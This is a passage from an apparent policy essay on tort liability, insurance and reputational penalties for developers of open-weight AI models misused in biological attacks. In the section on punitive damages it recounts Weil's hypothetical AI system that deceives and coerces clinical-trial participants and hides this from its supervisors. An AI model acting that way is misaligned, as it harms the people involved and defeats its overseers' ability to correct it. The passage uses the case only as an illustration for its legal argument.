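Some attackers would leave better evidence, such as a confession, notes, or a cloud company's billing records for rented computing power. So proof is possible, but it would depend on the attacker's mistakes, while the developer of a closed model can collect evidence from everyone who uses its service.

### Whether the attack would have happened anyway

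Even if victims could prove that the attacker used a particular model, the developer could argue that the attacker would have succeeded with textbooks and a search engine.

Experiments on uplift might help show whether a model made the difference in an attack, but average results can weaken a victim's case. If 10 out of 100 would-be attackers would succeed without AI and 14 would succeed with it, only four of those 14 needed the model. The chance that it made the difference in any one successful attack is therefore about 29%. The model would have to more than double the success rate for that chance to exceed 50%. The 1.4-fold improvement in this example matches the laboratory trial's combined estimate for a typical task, which was itself uncertain.

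A lawyer for the victims could reply that an attacker must complete several tasks, so a small advantage at each could add up to a large one overall. This is a fair argument, but the trial's main result showed no such effect. The lawyer could also cite the study of desk-based tasks, where AI more than tripled novices' accuracy. But the legal scholar Wendy Wagner found in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that courts differ on whether statistics are enough. Some accept an expert's opinion that the probability is above 50%, while others want evidence about the particular victim and product.

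The best evidence would be a conversation in which the attacker was stuck and the model solved the problem. A company that runs a closed model might have a record of that conversation, but with an open-weight model, the only record might have been on a computer that the attacker destroyed.

The developer could also argue that the attacker would otherwise have used a rival's model. Accepting this argument would excuse every developer whose model had a close substitute, and courts sometimes reject similar arguments. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, the person who started one of them usually cannot escape liability by pointing to the other. It is unclear whether a court would apply the same reasoning to a rival model that the attacker never used.

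### How the uncertainties multiply

Before releasing a model, a developer might estimate how likely future victims would be to prove each point, assuming they had already proved the points above it. The figures in this table are invented.

| What victims must prove | Weights published | Model kept closed |
|---|---|---|
| A particular person carried out the attack | 70% | 70% |
| That person used an AI model | 50% | 90% |
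| The model was this developer's | 70% | 95% |
| The attack would not have happened without it | 50% | 50% |
| The developer's carelessness made the difference | 50% | 50% |
| All of the above | 6% | 15% |

Each individual figure is at least 50%, yet victims of an attack with the published model would succeed only about one time in 16. In Shavell's example, a negligence rule stopped working once the firm expected to pay less than a fifth of the harm. Both totals are below that level, although a weaker threat of liability could still lead developers to take very cheap precautions.

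Ramakrishnan points out that the need to prove causation can reward a developer for choosing the riskier form of release. His example is a cyberattack, after which victims would find it harder to identify an open-weight model than one accessed through a service that keeps logs. With the figures above, publishing the weights would reduce the developer's expected payments even if it made an attack twice as likely. The payments would rise only if publication made an attack more than about 2.4 times as likely, which it might well do.

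He replies that negligence law partly offsets this incentive, because a developer that publishes weights without a good reason is more likely to be found careless. Under strict liability, its carelessness would not matter. The offset is only partial because victims must still prove whose model the attacker used. In the table, even if publishing the weights made it certain that victims could prove the last point, their overall chance would rise only to 12%, still below the 15% for the closed model.

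### When courts relax the rules

Weil thinks victims would struggle to prove that a developer's carelessness caused their harm. If the developer skipped a safety test, for example, victims would have to show that the test would have led it to withhold the model or add a safeguard that worked. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the rules when proof is this difficult. If a manufacturer failed to give a warning, some courts presume that the victim would have followed it.

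The best-known example is *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998). The federal government admitted that its staff had negligently prescribed a woman twice the maximum dose of a drug. She developed a rare lung disease and died. Her husband could not easily prove that the overdose was to blame, since a normal dose might have had the same effect. Judge Calabresi reasoned that doctors must avoid overdoses because higher doses are more likely to cause harm. When that kind of harm follows, a court may infer that the overdose caused it, and the defendant must then produce evidence that it did not.

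This reasoning would help victims of a biological attack if a developer had carelessly left out a safeguard against biological misuse. But the court relaxed the rules only on whether the overdose mattered. The husband still had to prove that the drug had caused the illness, which he did through medical experts who considered the timing and ruled out other known drug-related causes. Victims of an attack would still have to identify the attacker and the model. Abraham (2013) called the decision provocative, and because it applied Connecticut law, courts outside the state need not follow it.

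Courts have sometimes gone further. In a case Ramakrishnan describes, a ship's captain did not try to rescue a sailor who had fallen overboard, perhaps more than five hours earlier. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but an appeals court required full damages. Courts also greatly loosened the rules for workers with cancers caused by asbestos. A judge who saw strong evidence of recklessness might do something similar for the victims of a biological attack, provided they had some evidence that the attacker used the developer's model.

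### Sharing the blame among developers

If victims could not tell which developer was responsible, they might ask the court to divide the damages among several. California allowed this for DES, a drug that about 200 companies had sold to prevent miscarriages. Some women whose mothers had taken it developed cancer years later, and by then few could find out which company had made their mothers' pills.

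In an older case, two hunters had carelessly fired towards a man, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit him. The court held both liable unless one could prove the shot wasn't his. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (Mosk, 1980), the court declined to apply that rule directly to the drug DES, because the five companies in the appeal might all have been innocent. Instead, it let a woman sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay a share of her damages equal to its market share, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills her mother took. Lawyers call this market-share liability.

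The dissenting judge objected that a company could have to pay even when it had probably played no part in the woman's injury. Justice Mosk answered that, over many cases, each company would pay roughly for the harm its own pills had caused. That averaging works across thousands of similar injuries, but after a single biological attack, every developer except the one whose model was used would be paying for harm it had no part in.

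The DES companies also all used the same formula, whereas AI models differ in how much biological knowledge they contain and how hard they are to misuse. If damages depended on market share, a developer that had filtered its training data would pay as much as an equally popular competitor that had not, so developers would have less reason to filter.

There is also no good way to measure the market for free models. Download counts include people who never open the model and exclude copies that users pass on to one another. The most popular model for writing software may be of little use for making a weapon. Many leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so victims might be unable to bring the developers of a substantial share of the market before an American court.

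The rule about the two hunters could be more useful. If police found two models on the attacker's computer, and both developers had been careless, a court might require each developer to prove that the attacker had used the other's model. But this would work only once the evidence had narrowed the possibilities to a few developers.

### Why a developer might prefer not to know

The need for proof also affects what developers try to find out. People made ill by a chemical usually need research showing that it can cause their disease before they can sue, and often only the manufacturer is likely to do that research. A company that never tests its product for long-term dangers can therefore generally avoid liability for them, which Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance." She reported in 1997 that more than 80% of chemicals in commerce had no toxicity research available, and attributed this partly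 to the law.

A company that does test its product may suffer what Wagner calls a "penalty for knowledge", because the results can help victims sue. Some courts excuse companies whose testing was as good as the science of the time allowed, but a company cannot be sure which court will hear the case or whether the judge will think it did enough. Some companies do more than avoid research. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2024) argues that many have postponed or reduced their liability by controlling what scientists learn about their products.

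Wagner's argument applies only partly to AI, because it mainly concerns harms that appear years later and that nobody else is likely to study. A biological attack would make its victims ill much sooner, and outside researchers can test a model once its weights are public, so the developer cannot keep everyone ignorant of the risks. But those tests come too late to affect the decision to release the weights. A developer that never measures how much its model would help an attacker also leaves victims with less evidence that the attack depended on that model.

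Ramakrishnan adds that tests can show a developer knew about a danger, which could lead a jury to award punitive damages. He thinks strict liability would make this problem worse. Under negligence law, a developer can at least use its tests to show that it took care. When the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, the company replied that it had tested the GPT-4o model thoroughly before release. But records of hurried testing can help plaintiffs, and the family alleged that OpenAI had squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week.

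*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) is more optimistic, arguing that documenting how a company manages risks can make AI safer and reduce the company's costs. It also argues that a voluntary standard can influence a negligence case even if no law requires it. A developer that followed such a standard and kept good records would have a better defence. This gives careful companies a reason to test, but gives less reason to a company that suspects its model would fail and intends to publish it anyway.

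Developers' behavior fits both views. OpenAI published its worst-case biological tests of gpt-oss, so fear of creating evidence does not stop every company from looking for danger. But OpenAI seems unusual in this. Fear of lawsuits may not be the reason others hold back, since the tests are also expensive and Chinese developers have less to fear from American courts.

OpenAI's results were also convenient for the company, because a developer whose model was used in an attack would want to tell a court that the model added little to what rival models offered. A developer whose tests showed that its model was far more dangerous than any other might decide not to release it, which would be the best outcome. If it released the model anyway, it would have a strong reason to keep the results private, and outsiders might not know that it had run the tests.

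## What if the damage exceeds what the developer and its insurer can pay?

Victims of a biological attack could win in court and still collect very little. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, which is far more than any AI company could pay.

The shortfall also weakens deterrence, because a company has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond what it can pay for. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, adds that companies that cannot pay in full take up activities they should avoid altogether. An electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage, because $100 million is the most it can lose.

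### How limited assets change a developer's choice

To illustrate the problem, Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth $5 billion whose model might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. With no safety programme, the chance of a catastrophe is 2%. A basic programme costs $10 million and reduces the chance to 1%, an advanced one costs $50 million and reduces it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and reduces it to 0.1%.

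The table adds the cost of each programme to the expected harm to society or, in the last two columns, to the damages a firm can expect to pay under strict liability. All costs are in millions of dollars.

| Safety programme | Chance of catastrophe | Total cost to society | Cost to a firm worth $5 billion | Cost to a firm that can pay in full, if one claim in ten succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 4,000 | 100 | 400 |
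| Basic | 1% | 2,010 | 60 | 210 |
| Advanced | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 | 150 |
| Comprehensive | 0.1% | 400 | 205 | 220 |

The comprehensive programme is the best for society because it costs $150 million more than the advanced one but removes another $800 million of expected harm. However, a firm worth $5 billion would save only $20 million in expected damages by spending that extra $150 million. Its cheapest choice is the basic programme, which leaves the chance of a catastrophe ten times as high as the comprehensive programme would.

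Negligence law gives the firm a stronger incentive to take care, but only if the care the court requires is not too expensive. If the court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the firm can spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is cheaper than the basic programme's expected cost of $60 million. If the court would insist on the comprehensive programme, the firm would have to spend $200 million to avoid liability, so it would choose the basic programme and risk being held liable.

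Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives the firm a significant incentive to adopt either of the stronger programmes, but his figures support this only for the advanced one. The other costs $200 million, and the threat of damages could not justify spending that much because the firm expects to lose only $100 million even with no safety programme. The firm would therefore take weaker precautions if courts required the best programme than if they required the second best.

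Shavell's model treats care as effort, not money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later analysis, finds that if care costs money, a firm that cannot pay in full may take more care under strict liability than under negligence. The firm cannot lose to victims what it has already spent on safety, which makes safety a little cheaper. In this example the effect is negligible, changing each of the costs for the firm worth $5 billion by at most $250,000.

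A much richer developer such as Amazon, which publishes open-weight models, could probably survive a judgment that would destroy a start-up. With the figures above, a firm under strict liability would choose the comprehensive programme if it could pay at least about $38 billion, which is less than a fifth of the harm.

But that assumes every claim succeeds. The table's last column shows a firm that can pay the full $200 billion but expects only one claim in ten to succeed. Its expected damages are the same as if every claim succeeded but it had only $20 billion, and it chooses the advanced programme. A negligence rule requiring the comprehensive programme would not change that choice, because the advanced one would still cost the firm $50 million less.

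For a rich developer, the difficulty of proving which model an attacker used can weaken deterrence more than any limit on the developer's assets. Courts could not fix this by multiplying the award by ten, because a $200 billion award that the firm could pay would become a $2 trillion award that it could not.

### When a firm has little left to lose

Poorer firms take even less care. With the same figures, a developer worth less than $1 billion would not pay for the basic programme.

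Limited assets can also make the more dangerous of two releases look attractive. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer can choose between a release with a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage and a more profitable one with a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Either catastrophe would bankrupt the developer, so under strict liability it has no financial reason to give up the extra profit. Under negligence law, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the company took reasonable care, and its lawyers could use that argument against colleagues who wanted to hurry.

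A firm that is already failing has the most reason to release a model without further testing. For example, a start-up may run out of money this year unless its next model attracts customers. It will certainly fail if it spends another six months on testing, but it may survive if it publishes the weights now. Larger damages would not deter it, because a catastrophe could only bankrupt it and it would go bankrupt anyway if it waited.

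Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists the struggle to stay in business and the hope of a government rescue among the pressures that distort firms' safety decisions. Congress encouraged that hope when it capped the airlines' liability after September 11.

One remedy is to make a richer party share the liability. Shavell suggests this can reduce risk if that party, such as a parent company, has some control over the firm. Several AI start-ups depend on large technology companies for money and computing power, and Suzanne Adams's estate sued Microsoft as well as OpenAI. But shareholders are not normally liable for a company's wrongs, and an investor with no say over a release cannot make it safer.

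Legislators could instead let only firms with substantial assets publish powerful models. Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such a rule also excludes people whose activity is worth its risks. Among developers of open-weight models, it would exclude universities and non-profits before any large company.

### Punitive damages for near misses

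In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes making developers pay for catastrophes that could easily have happened. He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million.

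The jury also finds that using this system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Each participant would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

This avoids the limit on assets because the developer pays while it is still solvent. But the award would have to be much larger if most dangerous systems never caused a smaller accident. If only one in ten led to a successful lawsuit over one, the award would have to be $20 billion to have the same effect, and many developers could not pay that either.

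Existing law is a serious obstacle to Weil's proposal. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, though Weil argues that state courts or legislatures could drop that requirement. The Constitution also limits the size of awards, and states cannot change that limit. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the victims' losses would be constitutional, and Weil's award is 200 times their losses.

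Juries would also have to estimate the likelihood and cost of something that never happened. Weil answers that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly. A jury would be better placed to make it than a regulator writing rules in advance, because the jury would know how the system had failed.

The scheme could also fail if a catastrophe comes without any smaller case before it. Weil accepts this possibility but sees no strong reason to think it likely. It seems quite likely for biological weapons, because attacks are rare and a plot that fails early leaves no victims who could sue.

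Or developers might prevent small harms but not large ones. A developer could train its open-weight model to refuse the crude requests that amateurs make. That might prevent small attacks and the lawsuits that would follow, but a skilled group could still remove the refusals and use the model for a larger attack.

In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil proposes that punitive damages for a smaller harm should be higher when the precautions against it would also have reduced the risk of a catastrophe. The principle is sound, but a jury would have to decide how well a safeguard would have worked against an attack that never happened.

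### Making developers pay for one another

Friedman would make the rest of the industry pay whatever the responsible developer could not. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, which officials would estimate from factors such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue. American insurers already cover the claims of failed insurers in a similar way.

Suppose ten developers are each worth $5 billion, and one of them is choosing among Ramakrishnan's safety programmes. Its own costs are the same as before, so it still prefers the basic programme. But a catastrophe could now cost the other nine a combined $45 billion. If the firm switched to the comprehensive programme, it would be $145 million worse off, and the others' expected losses would fall by $405 million. The others would therefore have good reason to press it to switch, or even to pay it to do so.

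Competitors also understand the technology better than most regulators do, and could agree on common safety tests if Congress protected them from antitrust suits. Firms might be more reckless if others help pay for the damage they cause. Friedman's simplest answer is that the others should pay only after the responsible firm has spent everything it has.

The proposal fits open-weight models badly. A company that gives its weights away may earn little from AI, and neither its computing power nor the size of its models indicates whether the weights can be downloaded. Chinese developers might refuse to contribute, and American companies would have little influence over what those developers release. Firms also have the most reason to take risks when they are close to ruin, and a large enough catastrophe could leave every contributor in that position at once.

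Friedman acknowledges that shared liability achieves little if courts rarely hold anyone liable. That may well be the case with open-weight models.

### When insurance makes firms safer

Insurance is the usual way to cover harm that exceeds what a firm can pay, but a firm that cannot pay in full has little reason to buy it. In an example from Shavell, someone with $30,000 might cause $100,000 of harm. If that person bought full cover, 70% of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Legislators can respond by making insurance compulsory, as most states do for drivers.

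Shavell finds that compulsory insurance makes firms more careful if insurers can observe their precautions, but can make them less careful if insurers cannot. Suppose the developer worth $5 billion had to insure against the whole $200 billion. An insurer that could judge the developer's precautions would charge a premium of $2 billion if the developer had the basic programme and $200 million if it had the comprehensive one, so the developer would choose the comprehensive one.

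An insurer that could not judge the firm's safety measures would have to charge the same premium whatever the firm did. The firm would then save money by having no safety programme, so insurance would double the risk from 1% to 2%. But a fair premium for a 2% risk would be $4 billion. Few releases would be worth that much to a firm of this size, so it might not publish the model.

No insurer sells a policy that large. In the April 2024 AXRP interview, Weil said that policies tended to top out at around $10 billion. If the developer had $10 billion of cover and the premium reflected its precautions, it would choose the advanced programme, which is an improvement but still not the best choice for society.

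### Why insurers are wary of AI

AI companies cannot buy anything close to $10 billion of insurance cover. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites press reports that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks. That much cover would not change the firm's choice in the example above.

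According to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026), some AI companies have considered insuring themselves by setting aside investors' money, and Anthropic is reportedly using some of its own funds for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. A biological attack could cost hundreds of times as much.

Large technology companies often use a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. CSIS describes this as merely dividing up a company's own balance sheet. Unless the captive buys insurance from an outside company, victims can collect no more than they could without it, and no outsider has a reason to check the parent's precautions.

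Insurers are also excluding AI-related damage from ordinary business policies. The Information, a technology news site, found that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests for such exclusions, according to CSIS. Insurers usually rely on their customers' losses being largely independent, so that premiums from all customers can cover the few who suffer losses. But a fault in one popular AI model could cause thousands of losses at the same time. Insurers also find it hard to see how their customers use AI.

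Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think such worries will prove exaggerated. Many existing policies cover AI without mentioning it, and they expect specialised policies to grow as cyber insurance did. That market began with very little cover and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States.

They may well be right about everyday harms such as bad advice from a chatbot, but the entire American cyber insurance market is less than a tenth the size of the damage in Ramakrishnan's example.

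### The argument over cyber insurance

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. It hoped companies would improve their security to get cheaper cover, much as homeowners install smoke detectors. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how this hope failed.

Companies kept most cyberattacks secret, so insurers lacked data, and attackers kept changing their methods. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers. Insurers relied on questionnaires, which could show that a company used encryption but not whether it used it well. Most insurers ended up basing premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so better security made little difference to the price.

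In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, the same two scholars (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) expect insurers to have at least as much trouble with AI. They list AI-assisted biological attacks among the risks for which insurers will probably never have enough incidents to build a statistical model. They also warn that insurers may reduce lawsuits without reducing harm. After cyberattacks, lawyers supplied by insurers have sometimes kept investigators from recording which safeguards were in place, because victims could use the record in court.

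Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, is more hopeful. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, though he finished the research before joining and the company did not fund it. He points out that cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously and agree on some of the safeguards to require. AI insurers could test models directly, which costs much less than testing a nuclear reactor to its limits.

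Trout also argues that crude premiums are better than none. Even an insurer that ignores a company's precautions charges more when the company does more business, which discourages the riskiest growth. This works for a closed developer that sells access to its models, but it works badly for a company that gives its weights away, because its revenue may stay low no matter how many people download them.

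His 2025 paper recommends requiring a few leading developers to carry insurance that covers only the catastrophes ordinary policies exclude. They could not meet this requirement with a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. Ideally they would form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Because the mutual would pay for a catastrophe caused by any member, it would benefit from safety research that no single developer wanted to fund, and would have reason to stop a reckless member.

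A mutual might also be large enough to influence which precautions a developer takes. Suppose it could pay up to $50 billion and based each member's premium on its precautions. For the developer in the example, the comprehensive programme and its premium would together cost $250 million, compared with $300 million for the advanced programme and its premium. The developer would then have a financial reason to choose the comprehensive programme, which is also best for society.

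It is hard to set the right premium for an event that has never happened. Trout notes that by the 1970s, nuclear insurers had estimated that a serious incident would occur about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. This was roughly right, while a government report had estimated once in 20,000 years. The insurers' estimate is impressive evidence that they can judge rare accidents, but a deliberate attack is harder to predict. Trout expects AI to be easier to insure than computer networks partly because fewer of its risks involve intelligent adversaries. Terrorism does involve them, and Schwarcz and Wolff have the stronger case on biological misuse.

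Insurers normally review a customer every year and can charge more or refuse to renew, but neither step makes existing copies of a model safer once its developer has published the weights. An insurer would therefore have to examine the model before release and either charge for many years of risk at once or, if the model looked too dangerous, refuse to cover it.

If insurance were compulsory, an insurer's refusal to cover a model would amount to a ban. Weil, who favours insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous abilities, accepts that they are partly a form of regulation. The insurer would do much the same job as a licensing agency, and would need the same ability to judge a model before anyone had misused it.

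### The nuclear model

Proposals to combine strict liability for AI with compulsory insurance date back to at least 2023. According to CSIS, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has since called on governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must.

Private insurers would not cover nuclear power at a price that American electricity companies could afford, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The act limited the companies' liability and made them buy insurance up to that limit. Today an operator must carry about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide whether to compensate the remaining victims.

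The contributions are a working example of shared liability, since every operator loses money if the worst-run plant has a disaster. Serious incidents have fallen more than tenfold, and Trout gives part of the credit to insurers, who inspect plants and rate their safety. But a federal agency also licenses and inspects every reactor, so it is hard to know how much insurance contributed.

Weil opposes copying the nuclear industry's limit on liability. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to make the most capable AI models safe, so developers need to worry about the very largest losses. His objection is strong for a company that could pay far more than the limit. But a limit of $16 billion would not reduce what a developer worth $5 billion could be made to pay, and compulsory insurance up to that amount would give it more reason to be careful.

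CSIS adds that nuclear insurance covers only about a hundred reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, while thousands of businesses may depend on the same AI model and be harmed by the same fault. A biological attack would be more like a nuclear accident, because the losses would come from one event. But nobody can find every copy of a published model to inspect it, as inspectors can with reactors.

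Strict liability could also make people pay twice for insurance. In an abstract that the law professor Christopher Robinette posted online, Mark Geistfeld points out that many victims already have health insurance. If AI companies had to insure against the same injuries, customers would pay for the extra cover in higher prices. This is a good reason not to apply strict liability to every AI injury, but it is less persuasive for a catastrophe that could overwhelm health insurers too.

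### Terrorism and pandemics

Insurers were wary of terrorism and pandemics long before they worried about AI. The September 11 attacks cost them $32.5 billion, according to Trout, and they quickly restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Major building projects stalled because banks would not lend without terrorism cover. Similarly, manufacturers withheld the swine flu vaccine in 1976 until Congress protected them from lawsuits.

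Congress responded in 2002 with a programme under which the government pays part of insurers' losses from a major terrorist attack. Britain had created a similar scheme in 1993, after bombings by the Provisional IRA drove insurers out of the market. But the American programme helps only with losses that a policy covers, and many policies exclude biological weapons.

Many business policies also exclude losses caused by viruses. In 2020, members of Congress proposed a federal programme for pandemic losses, but it did not pass. NTI's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* explains why infectious disease is so hard to insure. An outbreak can keep causing harm long after the release, the total harm depends on how quickly authorities contain it, and the victims may live in several countries with different courts and policies.

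If an attacker used an AI model to help spread a contagious disease, insurers might be able to use exclusions for AI, biological weapons and viruses to deny claims. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal scheme for AI losses too large for private insurers. That would help victims, but it could make developers less careful unless the government charged each developer according to the risk it created. To set those charges, officials would have to judge how dangerous a model was before its release, which insurers have found very difficult.

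## Does fear for its reputation restrain a developer?

After a disaster, a developer could lose customers, staff and investors even if no victim won in court and no insurer paid. Journalists can name the model that an attacker probably used without proving it to a judge, and customers can abandon a foreign company that no American court can reach. Fear for its reputation might therefore restrain a developer where lawsuits are weakest. The evidence for such losses is fairly strong when companies have cheated the people they do business with. But the developer of a misused open-weight model would have harmed outsiders, and companies that did so have usually lost little beyond what the law made them pay.

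### What fraud and recalls cost a company

Researchers usually estimate the cost of a damaged reputation from share prices, as Mitchell and Maloney did for airlines. They take the fall in a company's market value and subtract the fines, damages and other direct costs that investors should expect. The remainder is an estimate of the future business the company has lost.

*The Reputational Penalty Firms Bear from Committing Criminal Fraud* (Karpoff and Lott, 1993) applied this method to 132 cases of alleged or proven fraud by American companies between 1978 and 1987. When a company had defrauded private parties such as customers or suppliers, lost reputation made up more than 90% of the cost to the company. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied 585 firms that American regulators had pursued for misstating their accounts. The loss of reputation was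 more than 7.5 times the legal penalties, even without counting the part of the fall in share price that merely corrected earlier inflation.

Recalls can be expensive because they damage a company's reputation. In *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) examined recalls of drugs and cars, including 63 car recalls between 1975 and 1981, and estimated that a company's market value fell by about twelve times the direct cost of the recall. The result for cars is doubtful, though. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly re-examined the car recalls in 1988 and found little evidence of such losses. In other research, carmakers' share prices recovered most of the fall about a week later.

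### Whether customers can replace lawsuits

The legal economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that lawsuits may add little deterrence when customers punish unsafe companies severely. Buyers soon hear about the dangers of a widely sold product and stop buying it, and regulators watch popular products closely. They reviewed research on private planes, cars and the whooping cough vaccine, and found little sign that lawsuits had made any of them safer. Since lawsuits are expensive and raise prices, they doubted that product liability was worth its cost for widely sold products. They thought liability was more useful for products that sell in small numbers, because buyers and regulators know less about them.

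The tort scholars John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied the same year that these studies could not support such a broad conclusion. They also objected that Polinsky and Shavell had left out one purpose of tort law, which is to let injured people hold a wrongdoer to account. The case of General Motors' faulty ignition switch, which came to light four years later, supports their side. Neither buyers nor the regulator acted on the fault until one family's lawsuit exposed it, so market pressure on the company depended on the lawsuit.

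Polinsky and Shavell's argument about markets depends on buyers protecting themselves, so it is no reason to expect a market to protect people who aren't buyers. The argument may still be right about many consumer goods.

### When the victims are outsiders

Pollution is a good test because it mostly harms people who have no dealings with the polluter. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies accused of breaking environmental laws lost market value about equal to their legal penalties. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and the first report of an allegation reduced a company's share value by 1.69% on average. Companies facing larger fines or damages lost more, but the type of harm made no clear difference. Reputation might have accounted for about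 a fifth of the loss, though this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) repeated the analysis in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* and confirmed the result. They then applied it to more recent cases and again found no significant reputational penalty on average. Legal penalties had grown in dollars but shrunk relative to the companies' value, so the total punishment had become weaker.

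An earlier working paper, *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, 1999), explains why this happens. If an electroplating company dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer and ruins the fishing downstream, the fishermen cannot punish it by refusing to buy from it, because they were never its customers. The customers could, but the plating is as good as before, so they have no selfish reason to leave. By contrast, a company that cheats its own customers gives them an obvious reason to go elsewhere.

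Customers might still leave on principle, or suspect that a company careless about pollution is careless about quality too, but the results suggest that these reactions are usually weak. Karpoff and colleagues conclude that, if the total penalty should equal the harm, legal penalties have to be larger where damage to reputation adds nothing.

The damage that misconduct does to a firm's reputation is easier to measure in British financial cases than in American ones. American investigations often become public in stages over several years, which makes it hard to tell what investors are reacting to. Between 2001 and 2011, British regulators announced each case only once, after they had decided the penalty. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) measured how share prices reacted to these announcements. When a firm had wronged its customers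 or investors, its reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine, but when it had wronged third parties, the announcement had no effect on its share price.

The outsiders in that study included people harmed by money laundering, which makes the study more relevant to AI than the pollution cases. Like the developer of a misused model, a bank with poor checks on money laundering provides a useful service that criminals exploit to harm strangers. Investors apparently did not expect the bank's honest customers to object much.

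All these studies examine companies that had already misbehaved, so they miss the ones that behaved well because they feared disgrace. They do show that such a fear would usually be exaggerated when the victims are outsiders, and a well-advised company could learn this from its competitors' experience.

In his work on insurance, Trout also separates accidents that hurt a company's customers from those that hurt third parties. He expects liability to matter more for third parties because the market does less to protect them. For example, AI companies work hard to stop their models from inventing facts because customers want reliable answers, but preventing a rare catastrophe gives a company no comparable advantage over its competitors.

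Trout's categories cover accidents, but most victims of a biological attack would be in the same position as the third parties. Biological safeguards can even make a model less attractive to paying customers, since a filter that blocks an attacker's questions may also block a vaccine researcher's.

### Whether a catastrophe would be different

Very large industrial disasters provide mixed evidence on whether people would turn against a company whose model had helped in a biological attack. One might expect them to, because an attack that killed thousands of people would attract far more attention than a chemical spill, and the dead might include the company's customers.

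In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide subsidiary's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people living nearby. Union Carbide settled for $470 million and stayed independent until Dow Chemical bought it in 2001. BP lost about half its market value in the two months after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. The economists Barrage, Chyn and Hastings found that some customers punished BP, whose petrol stations sold about 4% less fuel in the month after the spill. But BP eventually paid more than $60 billion in clean-up costs, penalties and compensation, so investors had good reason to sell their shares even without a customer boycott.

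Even customers who lost relatives in an attack would have less reason to leave an AI developer than defrauded customers have to leave a dishonest company. Leaving protects a defrauded customer from further fraud, but it does almost nothing to protect an AI developer's customer from the next attack, because one lost account will not change what the developer releases and the published weights remain available. Customers who left would be giving up a useful service mainly to express anger. Many might do so for a while after a mass killing, especially if a similar service were available elsewhere.

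A developer's reputation with its employees may matter more than its reputation with customers. AI companies compete for a small number of skilled researchers, who can leave easily and often have strong views about the technology's dangers. In 2018, Google decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon after thousands of employees protested about the harm it might do to strangers. But their influence did not last, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

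In Ramakrishnan's example, the developer is worth $5 billion and the $10 million basic programme halves a 2% risk of catastrophe. If nobody could sue, the programme would be worth buying only if outrage after a catastrophe would cut the company's value by more than $1 billion, or a fifth. A fall of 1.69%, the average after an environmental allegation, would cut it by about $85 million.

If outrage were certain to destroy the company, the company would buy the basic programme, just as it would if it were certain to lose in court. Outrage can therefore make up for lawsuits that victims would fail to win, but not for the limit on what the company can lose.

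### Which developers have a name to lose

Developers that sell AI services to businesses probably have the most to fear. After an attack with a developer's open-weight model, a bank's customers and regulators may object to its use of the same developer's closed model, even though the bank is in no greater danger than before. Business customers also find it hard to judge an AI system themselves, as Trout notes, so they may treat a public disaster as evidence about everything the developer sells.

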